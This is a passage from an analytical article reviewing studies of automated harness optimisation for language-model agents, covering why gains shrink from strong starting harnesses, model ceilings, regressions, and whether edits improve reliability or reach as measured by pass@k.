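A stub starts with a score of zero, so its lift, normalised gain and final score are all equal. They measure how good an agent the optimiser can write from scratch within the budget. Most of the score may come from the first working version.

On Terminal-Bench, the average agent built from the stub scored 0.309, a gain of 31 points. The shell loop, a simple working agent, scores 0.241, so roughly 24 of those points correspond to having a working agent and only about 7 to improving on one. Optimisers that started from the shell loop finished 10 points above it.

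The stub results are therefore a poor guide for anyone who already has a working agent. Excluding them leaves only two starting harnesses per benchmark, but normalised gain still falls steeply between the two, from 0.163 to 0.023 on GAIA and from 0.132 to 0.019 on Terminal-Bench.

### Existing harnesses as an alternative start

Ursekar and colleagues also ran five existing harnesses without changes on all four tasks in their benchmark. The last column below, a new calculation, is the average score of the 45 harnesses that the optimisers submitted in the main experiment:

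| Task | Starting harness | OpenCode | goose | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | Terminus-2 | Starting harness after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 0.341 | 0.727 | 0.505 | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.687 | 0.65 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.462 | 0.434 | 0.615 | 0.657 | 0.701 | 0.439 | 0.62 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.241 | 0.607 | 0.434 | 0.393 | 0.364 | 0.333 | 0.34 |
| GAIA | 0.000 | 0.469 | 0.207 | 0.508 | 0.172 | 0.202 | 0.31 |

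The average optimised agent scored below the best existing harness on every task. The best optimiser combination beat that harness on OfficeQA (0.78) and BrowseComp-Plus (0.76), but not on Terminal-Bench or GAIA. A developer with a crude agent may therefore gain more from testing a few existing harnesses than from optimising that agent.

The developer would have to test the harnesses on the task in question, because none is strong on every task. Mini-swe-agent scores highest of the five on OfficeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, but lowest on GAIA and second lowest on Terminal-Bench.

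OpenCode scores 0.607 on Terminal-Bench here, but only 0.380 as a starting harness. On GAIA, its two scores are almost the same, 0.469 and 0.475. The Terminal-Bench scores differ because the starting version calls the target model through a generic client instead of OpenCode's built-in one and runs more slowly. It timed out on 45 of 111 trials, against 9 for the standard version, and a timeout scores zero.

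The timeouts can account for nearly the whole gap. Among the trials that finished in time, the slow version solved about 64% and the standard version about 66%. The comparison is imperfect because the trials that finish in time are probably easier, but it suggests that the two versions solve tasks about equally well.

The starting harness that scored 0.380 is thus a mature agent with a slow connection to its model. If the optimisers were free to replace the client, they could have gained at least 23 points, but on average they gained about one. Those 23 points weren't available if the client was part of the fixed setup, so we can't tell from the gap between the two OpenCode scores how much room for improvement the optimisers had.

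### How much of the decline is arithmetic?

Ursekar and colleagues stress that normalised gain falls "despite normalization for remaining headroom". But they measure headroom up to a perfect score. If the best possible score, S*, is below 1, normalised gain would fall as the starting score rises even if the optimiser always captured the same share c of the true headroom up to S*.

To see how much of the decline this could explain, we can fit a constant share to the published results. Lift is then c × (S* − s₀), which is a straight line in the starting score s₀. The best-fitting lines give a share of 0.50 and a ceiling S* of 0.63 on GAIA, and a share of 0.79 and a ceiling of 0.38 on Terminal-Bench:

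| Benchmark | Starting score | Observed normalised gain | Gain with a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 0.000 | 0.310 | 0.312 |
| GAIA | 0.475 | 0.163 | 0.146 |
| GAIA | 0.596 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.000 | 0.309 | 0.304 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.241 | 0.132 | 0.149 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.380 | 0.019 | 0.005 |

All six values are within 0.02 of the observed ones. This is a weak test, because each line has two adjustable numbers and only three points to fit. Still, it shows that normalised gain can fall from 0.31 to almost nothing even when the share the optimiser captures doesn't decline.

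But the fitted ceilings are too low. Claude Opus 5 reached about 0.67 on GAIA and 0.45 on Terminal-Bench, so S* must be at least that high, apart from any luck in those averages. With these scores as the ceilings, the average optimiser captured the following shares of the headroom:

| | Weakest start | Middle start | Strongest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (ceiling 0.67) | 46% | 44% | 13% |
| Terminal-Bench (ceiling 0.45) | 69% | 48% | 17% |

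On GAIA, the share is the same whether the optimiser starts from the stub or from OpenCode, but it drops when the optimiser starts from the functional agent. On Terminal-Bench, it falls at each step. A higher ceiling would make both declines steeper. For example, if the ceiling on Terminal-Bench were 0.607, the standard OpenCode's score, the shares would be 51%, 27% and 5%.

The drop at the strongest starts is less certain than it looks in the table, because both the lift and the remaining headroom are small there. If the functional agent's true score were 0.576 instead of 0.596, its mean lift would be 2.9 points and its share would be about 31%. Much of the decline in normalised gain seems to come from a ceiling below 100%, and optimisers probably also capture a smaller share of what is left when they start from a strong harness.

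### The ranking of optimisers depends on the start

On GAIA, Claude Opus 5 had the highest mean gain from all three starting harnesses, but the ranking of the other models depended on the start. GPT-5.6 Sol could write a new agent about as well as Opus but was much worse at improving a working one. From the stub, Sol's mean normalised gain was 0.38, against 0.40 for Opus. From OpenCode, it was 0.08 against 0.28, and from the functional agent, Sol gained nothing on average, against 0.13 for Opus.

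On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest gain when starting from the stub and from OpenCode, while Opus was clearly ahead when starting from the shell loop. The OpenCode result means little because all five models had average gains between 0.01 and 0.03 there. Ursekar and colleagues conclude that a ranking of optimisers holds only for the starting harness used to produce it.

### Other experiments with more than one start

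Several later studies also optimised different starting harnesses with the same target model. Most did so as a side experiment, with one run per starting harness.

*HarnessFlow* compares each benchmark's own reference agent with OpenHands, an elaborate general-purpose coding agent, on TAU2-bench (customer service), AppWorld (tasks that involve everyday apps) and BigCodeBench-Hard (programming). *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares two starting harnesses for command-line tasks and two for text classification. The command-line harnesses are the AHE seed, a minimal agent with a basic shell tool, and Terminus-2, an existing terminal agent. The classification harnesses are NoMemory, which stores no labelled examples, and FewShotAll, which puts every labelled example it has seen into the model's prompt.

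| Benchmark | Lower-scoring start | Higher-scoring start |
|---|---|---|
| TAU2-bench | Reference agent: 64.0 to 81.8 (+17.9) | OpenHands: 71.8 to 76.0 (+4.2) |
| AppWorld | OpenHands: 66.3 to 79.6 (+13.3) | Reference agent: 72.0 to 80.8 (+8.8) |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | Reference agent: 28.3 to 32.5 (+4.2) | OpenHands: 30.8 to 32.2 (+1.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | AHE seed: 16.4 to 19.4 (+3.0) | Terminus-2: 18.2 to 19.4 (+1.2) |
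| Text classification | NoMemory: 68.6 to 72.0 (+3.4) | FewShotAll: 75.7 to 75.9 (+0.2) |

The lower-scoring start gained more in all five comparisons. AppWorld is the most informative because OpenHands, the more elaborate harness, started with a lower score there than the simple reference agent and gained more. On the other two *HarnessFlow* benchmarks, OpenHands started ahead and gained less. This suggests that the starting score predicts the gain better than the harness's complexity does. The two could not be separated in the comparison of Pawn and Knight.

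The final scores are less consistent. NoMemory finished below the unoptimised FewShotAll, just as the stubs in *HarnessOpt-Bench* finished below OpenCode. But on TAU2-bench, the weaker start finished almost six points higher. This may be due to luck in the search. When *HarnessFlow* changed only the rule for choosing which earlier harness to edit next, runs from the same reference agent ended at 74.2 and 72.8 instead of 81.8. Both of these lower scores are below the result from OpenHands.

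With a long search, a weak starting harness may also catch up with a stronger one. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) describes seven runs, each with 50 rounds of edits, on harnesses that select video frames for a model to answer questions about. Six runs began with simple harnesses and gained 1.4 to 5.8 points on the held-out set. The seventh began with an established frame-selection method and gained 1.1. It reached 70% on the validation set in the second round, while the runs that began with simple harnesses and could change the same parts took 4 to 15 rounds to do so. But its final held-out score of 68.2% was within the range of the other six, 64.8% to 68.3%.

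Random error can produce part of this pattern. If two harnesses are equally good, the one that happens to score lower at first will seem to gain more, because its next score will probably be closer to its true average. This is a serious problem when the starting scores are close. *Harness²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) optimised agents from OpenCode and Codex starts, with two target models on three benchmarks of professional work, giving six pairs of starts. Its method makes new edits to the harness for each task, without access to correct answers. The lower start gained more in five of the six pairs, but the starting scores were no more than three points apart in five of the six, and the standard deviations between runs were about one to three points.

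The one pair with a large difference, Gemini 3.5 Flash on legal tasks, follows the same pattern as the *HarnessOpt-Bench* averages. Codex, the weaker starting harness, rose from 71.6 to 75.6, while OpenCode rose from 79.9 to 81.9, so Codex gained twice as much but still finished about six points behind.

*RLDISCOVER* (2026), in which language models improve reinforcement-learning algorithms instead of harnesses, suggests that whether a weak start can catch up depends on how far behind it begins. Starts from state-of-the-art algorithms gained 9% on average, and the system's own starts gained 35%. When the initial gap was under 17%, the weaker start finished ahead on every task. Starts kept their lead only when it was about 30% or more. The gap between a stub and a working agent is larger than that. The shell loop and OpenCode starts on Terminal-Bench are closer in points, which may be why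 some optimisers overcame that gap.

Nor does a low starting score guarantee a large gain. Yu and colleagues took harnesses that they had optimised for Claude Opus 5.5 and ran them with Gemini 3.8 Flash, where all four scored lower than the simple harnesses they had grown out of. They then optimised both kinds of harness for Gemini, with no record of the earlier edits:

| Task | Lift from the simple harness | Lift from the lower-scoring, Opus-optimised harness |
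|---|---|---|
| Command line | +3.0 | +4.2 |
| Engineering design | +1.7 | +7.8 |
| Text classification | +4.4 | +2.5 |
| Office work | +9.1 | +5.0 |

The harness that started with the lower score gained more in two of the four cases and less in the other two. On office work, it started 5.5 points behind and finished 9.6 points behind. A harness can score poorly because it lacks something easy to add, or because it has features that suit the model badly, which the optimiser must recognise and remove.

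Many published gains come from deliberately weak starts. *HarnessCompass* (2026) begins with a short prompt and a single shell command as the only tool, so that the optimiser adds and tests every later component. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) uses a similar minimal start for every setting to keep the results comparable. Starting this way is good experimental practice, but it makes the gains larger than a developer with a mature agent should expect. In *HarnessFlow*, the optimised agents beat the reference agents by an average of 10.9 points over six benchmarks, and beat Codex, the best existing harness in the comparison, by 4.7 points.

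## Why would headroom shrink as an agent gains tools and capabilities?

When two harnesses share a model, the higher-scoring one has less headroom by definition. But an optimiser that adds ten points to a weak agent often adds only one or two to a strong one, and the definition doesn't explain why. A strong agent may already have the parts that were most worth adding. Its remaining failures may be beyond the model, or they may have so many different causes that no single edit fixes many of them. The optimiser may also break about as many tasks as it fixes. Several of these can be true at once, but a developer needs another model if the current one has reached its limit, and better tests if the optimiser keeps breaking tasks the agent used to pass.

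### Missing parts

An agent that cannot open PDFs fails every question that depends on one. Adding a PDF reader can fix many of those failures together, but the optimiser can make that gain only once. Pawn's best run, in which the optimiser added a Wikipedia search, fits this pattern. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) describes another case, in which the harness for a website-administration task lacked a structured tool for finishing the task, and the winning edits began by adding one.

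*VeRO* tests this more directly by comparing optimisers. One version of Ursekar and colleagues' optimiser could edit only prompts, tool descriptions and parameters, while the default version could edit all of the agent's code. On GAIA, where the agent started without any tools, the restricted version gained 4 points on average and the default version gained 19. However, the prompt optimiser GEPA gained 14 under the same restriction, so missing tools can explain only part of the default version's gain, even for an agent that had none.

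A new tool may also add little until the agent has instructions for using it. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), an optimised harness raised the success rate of a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, by 36.1 points on SEC-bench, a set of software-security tasks. Removing the three new tools lowered the rate by 30.4 points, and restoring the original instructions instead lowered it by 35.5. So the new tools alone added less than one point, and the new instructions alone added less than six. An agent with good tools and poor instructions could gain more from its next edit than an agent with neither. This is an exception to the idea that each added part leaves less to gain from the next edit.

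Some tools hinder optimisation. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired software with and without a ready-made tool for finding duplicated code. Both versions initially scored 11.1%. After optimisation, the score rose to 22.2% without the tool but fell to 9.3% with it. The traces suggest that the tool took up steps and attention that the agent needed for more useful habits.

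### Missing rules and execution defects

The missing part is often a rule. The main experiment in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* covers software repair in eight programming languages with three models, and all 24 settings start from the same minimal harness.

One common problem was that agents added their own tests to existing test files. The benchmark grades a repair by applying its own hidden changes to the same files. If the two sets of changes collide, no test runs, and even a correct repair scores zero. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on C++ tasks, this accounted for 16 of the 18 failures examined in the first round. The optimiser then made three rounds of edits:

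1. It told the agent never to modify test files. The score on the tasks used for optimisation rose from 10% to 62.5%.
2. It added a reminder to build the project and run the failing test before submitting. The score rose to 72.5%.
3. It extended the rule about test files to another kind of file. The score did not improve, and the system discarded the edit.

On the held-out tasks, the score rose from 12.9% to 87.1%. The first rule fixed most of the failures, leaving no comparable problem to fix.

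Across the 24 settings, the optimised harnesses solved 256 held-out tasks more reliably than the starting harness. With the starting harness, the agent had edited a test file on 81% of these tasks and otherwise broken the test build on another 7%. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* calls such mistakes execution defects, because they come from how the agent works rather than from misunderstanding the bug. Settings with more of these defects also gained more, with a correlation of 0.81.

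The 88% is probably an overestimate of how much of the gain came from fixing execution defects. An agent that edits a test file may also have written a wrong repair, and the same defects may have been common on tasks that stayed unsolved. Editing a test file fails the task only because of how the benchmark grades repairs, so some of the gain comes from learning the grading rules.

Still, the experiment helps to separate the effect of missing rules from that of low starting scores. On C++ tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash started at 34.3% and gained 31.4 points, while GPT-5-mini started lower, at 22.9%, and gained only 4.3. GPT-5-mini made few of the detectable mistakes, so there was less for a rule to correct. However, each model also served as its own optimiser, and GPT-5-mini may have been a poor one. On Python tasks, where the detected defects were rarest, none of the three models gained anything.

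### The target model's ceiling

Some tasks may be too hard for the target model in any permitted harness. The main evidence comes from the five-task benchmark in *VeRO*, in which Ursekar and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as the target model throughout. The averages and lifts below are new calculations from their rounded scores for seven coding-agent optimisers, with three runs per optimiser on each task:

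| Task | Tools at the start | Starting score | Average after optimisation | Lift (points) | Best optimiser's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | None | 0.07 | 0.15 | +8.0 | 0.26 |
| TAU-Bench Retail | The benchmark's own | 0.38 | 0.46 | +8.4 | 0.55 |
| SimpleQA | Wikipedia | 0.61 | 0.68 | +7.4 | 0.74 |
| GPQA | None | 0.60 | 0.62 | +2.1 | 0.65 |
| MATH | None | 0.87 | 0.88 | +0.6 | 0.88 |

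Ursekar and colleagues found an average lift of around 8 to 9 points on the first three tasks, which depend on tools, and almost none on GPQA and MATH. The small gain on MATH is hard to interpret because the agent started only 13 points short of a perfect score. GPQA is more informative because the agent started at almost the same score as on SimpleQA, with the same model, but gained less than a third as much. The starting score therefore cannot explain the difference.

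The paper concludes that the model's capability limits scores on GPQA and MATH, because scores on both stayed flat across budgets of 2 to 32 evaluations. Switching the model from GPT-4.1 mini to Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, raised the starting GPQA harness's score by about 11 points. A search tool plausibly helps a model that lacks a fact more than one that cannot follow the physics.

But a flat budget curve shows only that more evaluations did not help this optimiser. A better optimiser might have found improvements it missed. It is hard to tell whether any headroom remains. In one MATH run, the optimiser changed both tools and prompts, and the validation score rose from 0.78 to 0.92, but the test score did not show the improvement.

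Failures in software repair also suggest a limit to what simple rules can fix. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* classified 4,582 failed attempts and found that 38.7% were wrong repairs, in which the patch applied and the tests ran but the program still misbehaved. Some of these bugs may be too hard for the model, though a harness that helped it find the right code might let it fix others.

If Knight started close to a ceiling on GAIA, that would explain why its best gain there was smaller than Pawn's, but nobody knows whether it did. Knight's best run reached 50.6%, so the ceiling is probably at least about that high, and it could be much higher.

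### More varied failures

Suppose a weak agent has 60 failures, 40 of them with the same cause, and a stronger agent has 20 failures with 15 different causes. One good edit might fix 40 failures in the weak agent but only two or three in the stronger one. The optimiser would then capture a smaller share of the stronger agent's headroom, even if every remaining failure were fixable.

In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how a task's variety affects the result of optimisation. They optimised harnesses for three small models on seven business tasks. They measured variety by recording the sequence of tool calls an agent made on each example and counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another, adjusted for length. A task counts as repetitive if its examples need similar sequences.

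They also ran a controlled version with two tasks, attendance auditing and budget approval. Each task had a pool of templates representing different workflows, such as tracking total costs or drawing on emergency funds. As they added templates, average accuracy after optimisation fell from 89.1% to 68.0%.

This is accuracy after optimisation, not lift. If the more varied sets were also harder for the original agents, the lift may have fallen by less than 21 points, or not at all. Across the seven tasks, the difference matters a great deal. Yang and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.96 between variety and accuracy after optimisation, so ordering the tasks by final accuracy also orders them almost exactly from most repetitive to most varied. The averages over the three models below are new calculations from the published results:

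| Task | Before | After | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance auditing | 38.5% | 77.6% | +39.0 |
| Budget approval | 54.9% | 77.1% | +22.2 |
| Writing website tests | 13.9% | 71.3% | +57.4 |
| Anomaly detection | 2.0% | 64.4% | +62.4 |
| Code refactoring | 41.5% | 52.4% | +10.9 |
| Stock alerts | 4.8% | 51.9% | +47.1 |
| Website management | 2.6% | 25.2% | +22.6 |

Lift has almost no relation to this order. Agents ended up more accurate on repetitive tasks, but they did not consistently gain more points on them. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ in many other ways, including how much room for improvement the starting scores left.

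The experiment also varied the task, so it doesn't directly test whether an agent's failures become more varied as its harness improves. The C++ example suggests they do, since one cause accounted for 16 of 18 failures at first and the later failures had other causes. *EMHO* (2026), which studies agents that navigate and handle objects, offers mixed support. In both domains, early edits mostly helped the agent recover from obvious execution failures. Other kinds of edit became more common later in object handling, but recovery edits remained dominant in navigation.

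If task variety is the obstacle, several specialised harnesses should do better than one general harness. In *HarnessX* (2026), optimisation improved 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but GPT-5.4 gained nothing on GAIA. The paper attributes this to using one harness for a mixed set of tasks, and separate variants for different tasks solved the problem. *Turbo Harness* (2026) edits an already optimised harness for each task, which raised the pass rate from 50.5% to 55.5% in one comparison. So the model can achieve at least some of the gains that a general harness misses.

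The later failures may also be harder to diagnose. In another test, *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* planted an obstacle that the agent could overcome only by learning a specific fact about its environment. The remedy appeared in an error message, but the optimiser instead wrote general advice about checking the work, and the score did not improve. Optimisers may be good at supplying familiar rules but much worse at finding unfamiliar ones, so the problems that need unfamiliar rules would remain after the others are fixed.

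### More successes to break

Edits can also cause regressions, and a strong agent has more solved tasks to lose. A simple model illustrates the effect.

Let p be the share of tasks that the agent solves before optimisation. Suppose the edited harness fixes a share f of the failures and breaks a share b of the successes. The failures make up 1 − p of all tasks, so the edits add (1 − p)f to the score and remove pb:

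lift = (1 − p)f − pb.

With invented rates of f = 0.2 and b = 0.1, out of every 100 tasks:

| Starting score | Tasks fixed | Tasks broken | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 2 | +14 |
| 40% | 12 | 4 | +8 |
| 60% | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| 67% | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | −4 |

The lift reaches zero when p = f/(f + b), which is two thirds here. It shrinks even though the optimiser is equally skilled in every row and no task is beyond the model. Preventing regressions helps a strong agent more than a weak one. If better testing halved the break rate to 0.05, the lift would rise by 1 point for the agent at 20% and by 3 points, from 2 to 5, for the agent at 60%.

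The model makes several assumptions:

- The fix rate is the same for weak and strong agents. If the strong agent already has the useful parts, or its failures are more varied or beyond the model, its fix rate will be lower and its lift will fall faster.
- The break rate is also the same. A complicated harness could be more fragile, or it could have safeguards that make it more robust.
- The agent either solves a task or fails it. In reality, an agent may solve the same task in one attempt and fail it in the next, so some apparent fixes and breaks are luck.
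- The optimiser submits the edited harness even when it is worse. An optimiser with accurate tests would keep the original instead.

The assumption about the fix rate is especially doubtful when the agents use different models. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) reports that a model that started at 28% on the tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas gained the most, 7.0 points, while weaker and stronger models gained less.

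With one harness and one model, the formula can come close to real results. *HarnessCompass* breaks down the gains of a software-repair agent using GPT-5.4 by code repository. The last column uses a fix rate of 0.4 and a break rate of 0.1, chosen to match the data:

| Repository | Before | After | Lift (points) | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphinx | 35.2% | 58.0% | +22.8 | +22.4 |
| pytest | 52.6% | 68.4% | +15.8 | +13.7 |
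| Django | 59.3% | 70.1% | +10.8 | +10.4 |
| scikit-learn | 73.4% | barely changed | about 0 | +3.3 |

A different mix of failures in each repository could produce the same gains, so this is not evidence that the edits broke a tenth of the solved tasks.

Losses are better evidence of breaking, because an optimiser that had only run out of improvements would leave the score unchanged. *HarnessOpt-Bench* describes a mature agent as "easier to break" in its starting-harness experiment. There, GPT-5.6 Terra lowered the functional GAIA agent's average score with all three coding harnesses, by 2.4 points overall, although an error in the starting score could account for some of this. In *HarnessX*, a GPT-5.4 agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose to 63.6% after three rounds of edits, then fell to 50.9% by the fifth, which was still 5.4 points above its original score.

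Pawn and Knight fit this explanation less well. Half of the Pawn runs lowered the SimpleQA score, compared with one of Knight's 16, even though Knight started with more successes to lose on every benchmark. At Knight's starting score of 84.4%, the invented rates predict a loss of about 5 points, but Knight gained 1.0 on average. Its break rate must have been much lower than 0.1, unless the optimiser fixed an unusually large share of its few failures. Edits to a minimal agent like Pawn may be larger and riskier, which would raise its break rate.

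### How to tell the explanations apart

Average scores alone cannot separate a ceiling from a tendency to break things. The formula for lift can also be written as

lift = (f + b) × (f/(f + b) − p).

This has the same form as an optimiser that captures a constant share, f + b, of the headroom below a ceiling of f/(f + b). The straight lines that fit the *HarnessOpt-Bench* results well are therefore consistent with either explanation. If they reflect fixes and breaks, the GAIA line implies a fix rate of 0.31 and a break rate of 0.18. The Terminal-Bench line implies 0.30 and 0.49, which would mean that optimisers broke almost half of the tasks the harness had solved. That is about twice the break rate in three runs by Ursekar and colleagues on a well-engineered terminal agent, so breaking alone is unlikely to explain the decline on Terminal-Bench.

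Results for individual tasks would help more. An experimenter could run each task several times before and after optimisation, and repeat the runs without any edits to measure how many outcomes change by chance. If an agent gains nothing because it has reached the model's ceiling, optimisation should fix few tasks and break few beyond that chance level. If it gains nothing because newly broken tasks offset the fixed ones, there should be many of both.

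To test whether missing components explain the headroom, an experimenter could remove one from a strong harness and optimise the harness again. If optimisation then produces a large gain, but not when the component is present, that would show the component mattered. To test whether the variety of failures limits gains, they could sort the failures of weak and strong agents by cause and count how many tasks each edit repairs. They could also give the optimiser the same total budget to build either one harness or several specialised ones. The specialised harnesses should do better if variety is the obstacle, but make little difference if the remaining tasks are beyond the model.

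Running an agent many times on the same task is another way to look for the ceiling. If the agent succeeds once in 64 attempts, the task is not strictly beyond the model, and a better harness might make it succeed more often. A limit in the model becomes more plausible if the agent never succeeds with any harness. Kim and colleagues used up to 128 attempts per task to study what optimised harnesses gain.

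## Does optimisation let an agent solve new tasks, or solve the same ones more reliably?

Two agents can both score 50% for different reasons. One solves half of its tasks on every attempt and never solves the others, so it can gain only by starting to solve those. The other solves every task about half the time, so it could reach 100% by solving the same tasks more reliably.

An optimiser can raise a score by improving reliability, so that the agent more often solves tasks it already solves sometimes, or by extending reach, so that it solves tasks it never solved before. Kim and colleagues call the first elicitation and the second expansion. If harness edits mostly improve reliability, an optimiser can gain mainly on the tasks the agent solves only sometimes. Those gains run out as the agent comes to solve these tasks consistently, even if many other tasks remain unsolved.

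### Measuring reach with pass@k

It takes several attempts per task to tell whether an agent solves new tasks or solves the same ones more reliably. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary average score. As k grows, pass@k approaches the agent's coverage, the share of tasks it can solve at all.

Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy figure. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead run each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes, c. They then calculate the chance that k attempts drawn from those n include at least one success:

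pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. Suppose an agent solves a task in 2 of 10 attempts. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts from the ten, and 56 ways to choose three from the eight failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53.

An invented agent with three tasks and ten attempts at each shows how the measure separates the two kinds of gain:

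| | Task A | Task B | Task C | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 23% | 48% | 67% |
| More reliable harness | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 53% | 66% | 67% |
| Harness with more reach | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 53% | 82% | 100% |

Both new harnesses gain 30 points at pass@1. At ten attempts, the first gain has disappeared and the second has grown to 33 points.

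Pass@k has its own weaknesses. An agent that solves a task in 1% of attempts has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row, so "never solved" may only mean "rarely solved". More attempts also give the agent more chances to pass by a lucky guess. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k assumes an oracle that picks out the correct attempt, which a user often doesn't have.

The method became popular in a debate about reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights instead of its harness. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the trained models' reasoning paths were all already present in the starting models. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 trained models with their starting models on physics and mathematics. On each of the four problem sets, newly solved problems minus newly lost ones added at most 2.1 points to the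 average score.

### Classification tasks

Kim and colleagues asked the same question about harnesses. Their optimiser was Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 5 as the coding agent, and it could propose up to 40 harnesses in a run. In the first set of experiments, it built one harness for three tasks, with GPT-OSS-20B as the target model. The model had to diagnose a disease from a description of symptoms (Symptom2Disease), identify the criminal charges in a case (LawBench), and identify the starting chemicals of a reaction (USPTO). The starting harness put labelled examples into the prompt, while the optimised one retrieved relevant information for each case.

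| | Average score | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts | Newly solved | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease | 82.1% → 84.7% | 203 → 201 of 212 | 3 | 5 |
| LawBench | 18.9% → 44.0% | 53 → 56 of 100 | 7 | 4 |
| USPTO | 6.3% → 9.6% | 28 → 32 of 100 | 7 | 3 |

LawBench has the largest gain, 25.14 points, and most of it came from solving the same tasks more reliably. The 49 tasks that both harnesses solved at least once contributed 21.02 points, and at 64 attempts the gain shrank to 3 points. The seven newly solved tasks contributed 4.64 points, so the optimised harness solved them in about two thirds of attempts on average.

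On USPTO, by contrast, the seven newly solved tasks together added only 0.19 points, or fewer than two successes per task in 64 attempts. The starting harness could easily have missed such rare successes by chance. The starting harness left 72 of the 100 tasks unsolved and the optimised harness left 68, including 65 that neither solved. Most of the gap to a perfect score therefore came from tasks on which optimisation had no visible effect.

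On Symptom2Disease, the agent was already right so often that it had little room to improve. The small drop in coverage is not meaningful, because there are only 22 possible diagnoses. Random guessing would find the right one within 64 attempts in about 95% of cases, which is as good as either harness. At eight attempts, both harnesses cover about 92% of cases, compared with only 31% for random guessing.

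A single-attempt score can be a misleading measure of how many tasks an agent can solve. With one attempt per task on LawBench, GPT-OSS-20B with the optimised harness scored 16 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B with the starting harness. But the larger model was ahead from 11 attempts on, and after 64 attempts it had solved 60% of the tasks, compared with 56% for the smaller model. When Kim and colleagues optimised a harness for the larger model, its average score rose from 28.0% to 38.7%, but the share of tasks it solved within 64 attempts fell from 60% to 59%.

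Optimisation can reduce coverage when the harness moves to a new task. Kim and colleagues tried the harness optimised for GPT-OSS-20B on three other classification tasks, with labelled examples from each. With eight attempts, its coverage was 3 to 11 points lower than the starting harness's. The largest loss was on Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries. The harness selected its prompt based on the number and length of the labels, and for Banking77 it selected one that allowed several labels per answer. That suits LawBench, where a case can involve several charges, but each Banking77 query has only one correct label.

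### Interactive tasks

In the classification tasks, the harness can only change how the model uses a fixed set of information. When an agent searches or operates software, each action affects what it sees next, so an edit to the harness can give the agent information it could never have used before.

Kim and colleagues found a clear case on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. One question depended on the article about George Litto, the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The starting harness made two searches, but the second only restated the question. It did not retrieve the article in any of 128 attempts. The optimised harness searched for the name it had just found, retrieved the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

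Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* why retries can't replace such a change. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first learn who the director is and then search for that person. An agent limited to one search can't do this, no matter how often it tries. In their experiment, reinforcement learning with a search tool raised coverage on questions of this kind from 77 to 81 out of 100, but left it at 84 on mathematics problems without a tool. The increase is small, with five questions gained and one lost, but it fits the same pattern.

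Adding a missing tool can let an agent solve new tasks for a similar reason. Lin and Xu (2025) prove this in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* with an idealised example in which the answer depends on the output of a random function. A model that can call the function gets the output directly, while a model that can't has to guess, with a 1 in 2^m chance of being right for an output of m bits. Few real tools make this much difference, but an agent that gains its first file reader or web search may well solve tasks it could never solve before. Some of the large gains from optimising minimal harnesses may come from adding such tools.

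Optimisation also increased the number of AppWorld tasks the agent could solve at all. With GPT-OSS-120B as the target model, the starting harness solved 82.5% of the hard tasks at least once in 128 attempts, while two optimised harnesses solved 88.9% and 92.1%. If there were 63 hard tasks, as the percentages suggest, the number solved rose from 52 to 56 and 58.

Interaction does not guarantee more reach, however. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents*, optimised a terminal agent on 100 difficult command-line tasks and ran each task four times before and after:

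| Target model | Average score | Solved in all four attempts | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.8% → 64.0% | 37% → 51% | 71% → 73% |
| GPT-6-sol | 50.3% → 55.5% | 39% → 46% | 59% → 60% |

Nearly all of the improvement is in reliability. Even the small rise in the last column may not mean that the agent can solve new tasks, because an agent that succeeds more often is also more likely to succeed at least once in four attempts. But the method favours gains in reliability, because it looks for edits by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, and tasks that the agent never solves provide no such comparison. The results in the table are also for tasks the optimiser worked on. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which the optimiser had not used, GPT-6-sol with its optimised harness solved one more task in all four attempts and two more at least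 once.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different optimiser on the same benchmark. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, they found no reliable gain on previously unsolved tasks beyond what plain retries achieve.

### Hard questions

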